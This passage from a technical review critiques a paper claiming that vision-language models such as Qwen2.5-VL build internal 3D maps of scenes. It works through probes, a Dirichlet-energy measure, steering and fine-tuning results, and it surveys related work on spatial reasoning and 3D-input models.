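This is good evidence that colour and shape dominate the similarities between raw vectors. It doesn't explain why the probe for x failed, because a linear probe with weights $w$ on the projected vectors is also a linear probe on the raw ones:

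$$w^\top \tilde h = (w - BB^\top w)^\top h$$

If a linear probe can read x after the projection, a well-fitted one could already read it before, even if strong colour signals dominated the similarity scores. Wang and Gao don't report the $R^2$ for x after the projection, but in their plots the three largest remaining directions of variation follow the objects' true positions. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate that position accounts for 0.085% of the variance, unless that estimate missed most of the position signal.

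### The Dirichlet ratio

The paper's main measure of a map is the Dirichlet ratio, which tests whether objects that are close in space have similar vectors. It first gives each pair of objects a closeness between 0 and 1:

$$a_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is half the median distance between objects in the scene. The Dirichlet energy is the sum of the squared differences between vectors, weighted by closeness:

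$$E = \sum_{i<j} a_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2, \qquad \rho = \frac{E}{\text{average } E \text{ after shuffling the vectors among the objects}}$$

A ratio $\rho$ below 1 means that neighbouring objects have more similar vectors than they would if the vectors were assigned to objects at random. The distances between the three cubes are 1, 2 and 3, so $\tau = 1$.

| Pair | Closeness | Squared difference, raw | Squared difference, projected |
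|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | 0.607 | 101 | 1 |
| Blue and green | 0.135 | 68 | 4 |
| Red and green | 0.011 | 13 | 9 |
| **Energy** | | 70.6 | 1.25 |
| **Average after shuffling** | | 45.7 | 3.51 |
| **Ratio** | | 1.55 | 0.36 |

The red and blue cubes are neighbours, but their colours give them very different raw vectors, so the raw ratio is worse than that of a random assignment. After the projection, the ratio falls well below 1.

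In the real models, the ratio is lowest in the middle layers, and the projection deepens this dip. Wang and Gao infer that early layers extract low-level features, middle layers build a 3D understanding of the scene, and late layers turn it into language. The ratio alone can't support such a specific conclusion. A mirror image of the layout would have the same ratio, and a code for the column in a single picture would too if the columns happened to be spaced like the places on the floor.

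### The averaging could produce the map

Wang and Gao didn't compare the probes, the distance correlation or the Dirichlet ratio with a baseline that uses only image measurements. Such a baseline is especially important here because averaging over the frames can turn two-dimensional image positions into a floor plan.

Suppose three cameras face the centre of a floor from the west, south and east, and an object stands 2 m east and 1 m north of the centre. The table gives the object's position in each camera's view, ignoring perspective.

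| Camera | Right of the centre | Beyond the centre |
|---|---|---|
| West | −1 m | 2 m |
| South | 2 m | 1 m |
| East | 1 m | −2 m |
| **Average** | 0.67 m | 0.33 m |

The average, (0.67, 0.33), is a third of the object's position on the floor, (2, 1). For an object at $(x, y)$, the three cameras give $(-y, x)$, $(x, y)$ and $(y, -x)$, which average to $(x/3, y/3)$. If the cameras are spread evenly along a half-circle, the average is the object's position multiplied by $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. If they are spread evenly around a full circle, the average is zero.

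How far an object lies to the right of the scene's centre corresponds to its column in the picture. How far it lies beyond the centre corresponds roughly to its row, since the camera looks down and farther objects appear higher. So if a model encoded only each object's row and column, separately for every frame, the researchers would still get a floor plan by averaging its activations. Dan's probes of Qwen3-VL-4B recovered objects' positions in the picture almost perfectly, so that model does encode the 2D positions this would require. Perspective, drift and roll would distort the floor plan but not remove it.

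The researchers also used the renderer's outlines to identify which patches belong to the same object in different frames, so the model didn't have to recognise that the red cube in the first frame is the red cube in the ninth. Both steps of integration, matching objects across views and combining their positions, may therefore have taken place in the analysis.

The dip in the middle layers could suggest that the language model contributes something of its own. But *Grounding Isn't Knowing* reports that, in the same Qwen model, each token's row and column could be read best around layer 10. A 2D code can therefore also become clearer after the visual tokens enter the language model.

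A simple control would be to run each frame through the model separately, average the activations in the same way and compute the same scores. If the map were just as clear, the averaging would explain its clarity. Researchers could also test whether the last frame's tokens alone encode an object's position relative to the first camera. Causal attention prevents the first frame's tokens from containing information from later frames, so any layout that the model assembles from the whole video has to appear towards the end.

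Wang and Gao made a set of videos that would also help. The camera moves among the objects at eye height and often has one object or none in view, so averaging rows and columns would not produce a floor plan so easily. The paper describes these videos as a control but gives no separate results for them.

### Steering the probe instead of the answer

Wang and Gao tried to show that Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses the map by steering it at layer 12. They fitted a linear probe $P$ that predicts an object's coordinates from its vector, and chose a direction $v$ that moves the predicted x-coordinate and nothing else. As a control, they used a direction $v_\perp$ of the same length that the probe can't read:

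$$P(h + \alpha v) = Ph + (\alpha, 0, 0), \qquad P(h + \alpha v_\perp) = Ph$$

They added either $v$ or the control to the visual tokens of 15 objects from five scenes, testing each object at four strengths, and applied the probe again. The prediction moved in the intended direction in 54 of 60 trials with $v$ and 29 of 60 with the control.

The two equations predict this result before the model has processed anything, because the researchers chose $v$ to change the probe's output and $v_\perp$ to leave it unchanged. The experiment shows that the edit was still present when they read the probe. The shift was about 0.1 for an edit of 0.3, much smaller than the equations predict.

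The paper calls this its strongest causal evidence that the model uses the map. But the researchers never checked whether the edit changed the model's answers, as it would have to if the model relied on the edited positions. According to the appendix, the direction also came from a probe fitted to the ordinary vectors, not from the map they had extracted by projection, so even a change in the answers would have been only indirect evidence about that map.

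### What swapping the colours changes

Wang and Gao tested what the answers depend on by re-rendering 50 scenes with either the colours or the positions swapped among the objects. They asked the same questions about each version and counted how often the answer changed.

| Question | Colours swapped | Positions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer to a third? | 41.0% | 48.6% |
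| Is one object left of, right of, in front of or behind another? | 3.5% | 7.3% |

They argue that a model with a proper map would not change its answers when the colours change, and conclude that this model confuses an object's location with its appearance. But the questions identify objects by colour. In one, the model must say whether the purple sphere or the cyan cube is closer to the magenta cube. After a swap, the magenta cube may be somewhere else, or there may not be one. If two cubes of the same size exchange colours, the new scene is identical to one in which they exchange places, so a model with a perfect map should often change its answer. The 41.0% is therefore not evidence that the model confuses location with appearance.

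The second row is stronger evidence against the map. Scrambling the positions should reverse many yes-or-no answers about left and right, but only 7.3% changed. The model may have given nearly the same answer regardless of the layout. The appendix also labels the tested model as the baseline from the fine-tuning experiments, so it may not be the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Theorems about an ideal representation

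Wang and Gao's theorems are about a representation that minimises the Dirichlet energy. The theorems do not prove that the extracted map corresponds to physical space, although Wang and Gao say they have proved this.

Theorem 1 asks which set of vectors has the lowest energy. Setting all the vectors equal would reduce it to zero, so the theorem requires a minimum amount of variation in each of several directions. Let $L$ be the graph Laplacian, a matrix with $-a_{ij}$ off the diagonal and the sum of each object's closeness values on it. The energy then splits into separate terms:

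$$E = \sum_k \sigma_k^2\, u_k^\top L\, u_k$$

Each $u_k$ is a pattern of values across the objects, and $\sigma_k$ is its strength. The objective is lowest when the strongest patterns are the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. The first eigenvector has eigenvalue zero and gives every object the same value, so the second is the first that distinguishes between objects.

For the three cubes, that pattern is about (−0.59, −0.41, 1). It keeps them in the right order and puts red and blue close together. But the gap between blue and green is about eight times the gap between red and blue, while in the scene it is only twice as large. The ideal representation preserves which objects are neighbours much better than it preserves distances.

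By Theorem 2, if a very large number of objects fill a cube evenly, the first three informative patterns become $\cos \pi x$, $\cos \pi y$ and $\cos \pi z$. Each changes steadily from one side of the cube to the other, so together they specify an object's coordinates.

Both theorems follow from established mathematics, but neither is about pretrained VLMs. They apply only if the model's vectors are close to the minimum, and a ratio below 1 is far from enough to show that. The experiment also doesn't meet the conditions of Theorem 2. Its scenes have a handful of objects on a floor, and on a flat square the third pattern would be $\cos \pi x \cos \pi y$, not height.

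Three further theorems about training state that the ideal representation would make spatial comparisons linearly readable, that a model could then learn such comparisons from fewer examples, and that a moderate penalty on the ratio reduces spatial errors. The last theorem depends on a constant $\beta$ being positive, meaning that lowering the ratio also lowers the errors. The paper gives reasons to expect a positive $\beta$ but doesn't measure it.

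### Fine-tuning towards a map

The theorems motivate a training method that adds a normalised version of the Dirichlet energy to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\, \frac{\sum_{i<j} a_{ij}\,\|\tilde h_i - \tilde h_j\|^2}{\sum_{i<j} \|\tilde h_i - \tilde h_j\|^2}$$

Wang and Gao trained both models for 500 steps on 2,988 questions about synthetic videos. They used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model, and trained only nine middle layers.

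They then tested the models on two benchmarks of real scenes. VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor spaces, covering counts, sizes, distances, directions, routes and the order in which things appear. MindCube provides a few views of a scene, with questions about its hidden parts or about imagined viewpoints. The paper doesn't report the models' scores before training, but *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) does. It also includes a VSI-Bench baseline that always gives the most common answer.

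| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VSI-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MindCube | InternVL3-8B, VSI-Bench | InternVL3-8B, MindCube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance or most common answer | 34.0 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 33.0 |
| Before training | 32.3 | 36.0 | 42.1 | 41.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.3 | 41.3 | 36.7 | 45.2 |
| Penalty based on distances in the picture | 28.7 | 39.8 | 36.5 | 44.7 |
| Training to write out coordinates | 28.8 | 38.5 | 36.0 | 43.1 |
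| Dirichlet penalty | 35.6 | 48.3 | 42.4 | 51.7 |

The top two rows come from a different test procedure and use a smaller version of MindCube, so small differences between them and the other rows mean little. On VSI-Bench, the Dirichlet penalty beats ordinary fine-tuning by 6.3 and 5.7 points, but ordinary fine-tuning seems to have made both models worse. Compared with the models before training, shown in the top two rows, the gains are 3.3 points for Qwen and 0.3 for InternVL.

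Even these gains may come from how the paper averages the scores. VSI-Bench normally averages eight tasks, but Wang and Gao's totals are close to an average of ten columns. Three of those columns are for relative direction, one for each level of difficulty, and the penalty helps most on that task. Averaging their scores in the usual way gives about 33 for Qwen and 41 for InternVL, almost the same as before training.

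For relative direction, the penalty raises accuracy from the original 37.4% to about 48% for Qwen, and from 39.3% to about 44% for InternVL. But always giving the most common answer scores 47.9%, so a change in which answers the models favour could produce similar figures. Some other scores are hard to believe. InternVL gets 80.8 for absolute distance after ordinary fine-tuning and 89.1 with the penalty, whereas people score 47.0 and the original model 34.9. Its counting score falls from 66.1 to about 11. The columns may be mislabelled, or the scoring may differ.

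The results on MindCube are stronger, with gains of 12.3 and 10.2 points over the original models. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* shows why models with such gains should also be tested without images. A model trained on MindCube questions scored 51.7% with the images and 50.7% without them. Training InternVL3-8B on spatial questions with the images removed raised its VSI-Bench score from 42.1 to 50.2. Wang and Gao didn't train on either benchmark, so their models had less opportunity to learn the typical answers, but nobody has tested those models without images.

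### What the penalty contributed

The best evidence for the 3D target is that the penalty didn't help when Wang and Gao computed closeness from distances in the picture and left everything else the same. They present this baseline as the method of Kang and colleagues, who actually used a spatial-ID loss. Wang and Gao also don't say which of the 16 frames supplied the distances, or whether they searched for the best $\lambda$ for this baseline.

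With the Dirichlet penalty, Qwen's score on VSI-Bench depends heavily on $\lambda$. It is 29.5 at $\lambda = 0.3$, 35.6 at $\lambda = 3$ and 28.6 at $\lambda = 9$. According to the appendix, the main Qwen results use $\lambda = 0.3$, but the main table gives the score for $\lambda = 3$.

It is also unclear how often the penalty acted. According to the appendix, it covers only the objects that a question names. A question about left and right names two, and for two objects the vectors cancel out of the penalty:

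$$\frac{a_{12}\,\|\tilde h_1 - \tilde h_2\|^2}{\|\tilde h_1 - \tilde h_2\|^2} = a_{12}$$

This is a constant, so it can't change the model. If the code follows the description, only the questions that compare distances among three objects trained the map. Without the constraints in Theorem 1, the vectors that minimise the penalty all lie on one line. The paper relies on the ordinary loss to prevent this collapse.

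If the gains are real and come from the penalty, they would show that a VLM can learn a more map-like representation and that learning it helps with some questions about real scenes. They wouldn't show that the original model had or used a map, because training can create the structure it rewards. To test whether the trained model's answers depend on the map, researchers could measure the Dirichlet ratio before and after training, then delete the map from the trained model and see whether the gains disappear.

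*CaMo* (2026) finds that fine-tuning a VLM on spatial questions improves its answers to them but not its understanding of how the camera moved between views. It suggests that the model learns shortcuts suited to the benchmark.

### Similar features for the same place

Other studies of internal states have looked for agreement between views instead of a complete map. *3DRS* (2025) measured how well features correspond across views of the same scene in three multimodal models (LLaVA-Next-Video, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL). It sorted the examples in five 3D benchmarks into four groups by correspondence score, and accuracy rose from the lowest group to the highest.

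The trend is consistent with models relying on features that stay the same across views. But distinctive objects or small changes of viewpoint could improve correspondence and also make the questions easier. A chair also looks similar from nearby viewpoints, so its features can match across views without encoding where it is in the room.

*Imagine3D-LLM* (2026) trained a model to build a compact 3D representation of the scene in a set of summary tokens before answering. The reconstruction loss applied only to those tokens, but the image features also came to correspond better across frames. This is evidence that learning to reconstruct a scene changes how the rest of the model represents it. Like Wang and Gao's fine-tuning experiment, this result comes from a specially trained model, so we can infer little from it about what ordinary VLMs do.

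*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) comes closer to identifying a mechanism, but only for viewpoints described in text. It analyzes the layers and attention heads that models use to track a rotating viewpoint, and finds a small set of heads that play a key role. Fine-tuning only those heads improved performance. The models' overall performance was limited, and the study doesn't test whether the same heads combine information from photographs.

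The models' behaviour gives little reason to expect a reliable shared layout. Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, showed models two views of a scene in which one object had moved in a way that no change of viewpoint could explain. The models were much worse than people at finding that object. *Lost in Space?* (2026) asked VLMs how the camera had moved between two pictures. They succeeded on easier sets largely by using rules about the flat picture, which failed when the camera moved in depth or rolled about its line of sight. Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Lie Routing Vision Language Models for View-Robust 3D Understanding*, report that models can answer the same question about the same object inconsistently when the viewpoint changes.

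The models could still have a map that they fail to use. But a model that used a shared layout for all these questions should do better on them.

### Models that receive 3D coordinates

Some researchers give a VLM the shared coordinate frame directly. In Qwen-3D, Lin and colleagues supply Qwen2.5-VL with the depth of every pixel and the camera's position and orientation. The system then computes each patch's position in the room, using the camera geometry described earlier. If patches from several images fall within the same 5 cm cube, the system merges them into one token by averaging their features and coordinates.

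The researchers also replace the row and column in the rotary position code with the coordinates $(x, y, z)$, so attention between two visual tokens depends on how far apart their places are in the room rather than in the picture. They let visual tokens attend to each other in both directions, because points in a room have no natural order.

Qwen-3D's designers put room coordinates into its visual tokens, so finding them there with a probe would not be surprising, but the model would make a useful positive control for Wang and Gao's method. A clear map in an ordinary VLM that sees the whole video would be much more convincing if the method also recovered the known coordinates in Qwen-3D and found nothing comparable when an ordinary VLM processed each frame alone.

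*Cog3DMap* (2026) also supplies a map, but builds it from images. A separate reconstruction model, Point3R, estimates the 3D positions, and the system attaches visual and geometric features to each point, then passes these features to Qwen3-VL. The system has no 3D rotary position encoding, so the language model has to infer the positions from the geometric features.

The map can also stay outside the VLM. *From Views to Worlds* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a scene from the given views and lets the VLM explore it through function calls. The VLM can turn or move a virtual camera and receive a new picture, or ask in words how two viewpoints are related. This improved existing VLMs without further training. After training in how to explore, the system scored 48.5 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on the smaller version of MindCube.

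The reconstruction uses the same pictures, so these gains suggest that ordinary VLMs don't extract everything they could from the original views. However, the reconstruction model also adds information about 3D geometry from its own training, and some of the benefit may come from giving the VLM more pictures. Tian and colleagues also found that smaller VLMs often stopped exploring too early or repeated uninformative actions, so even an accurate external map helps only a model that can use it.
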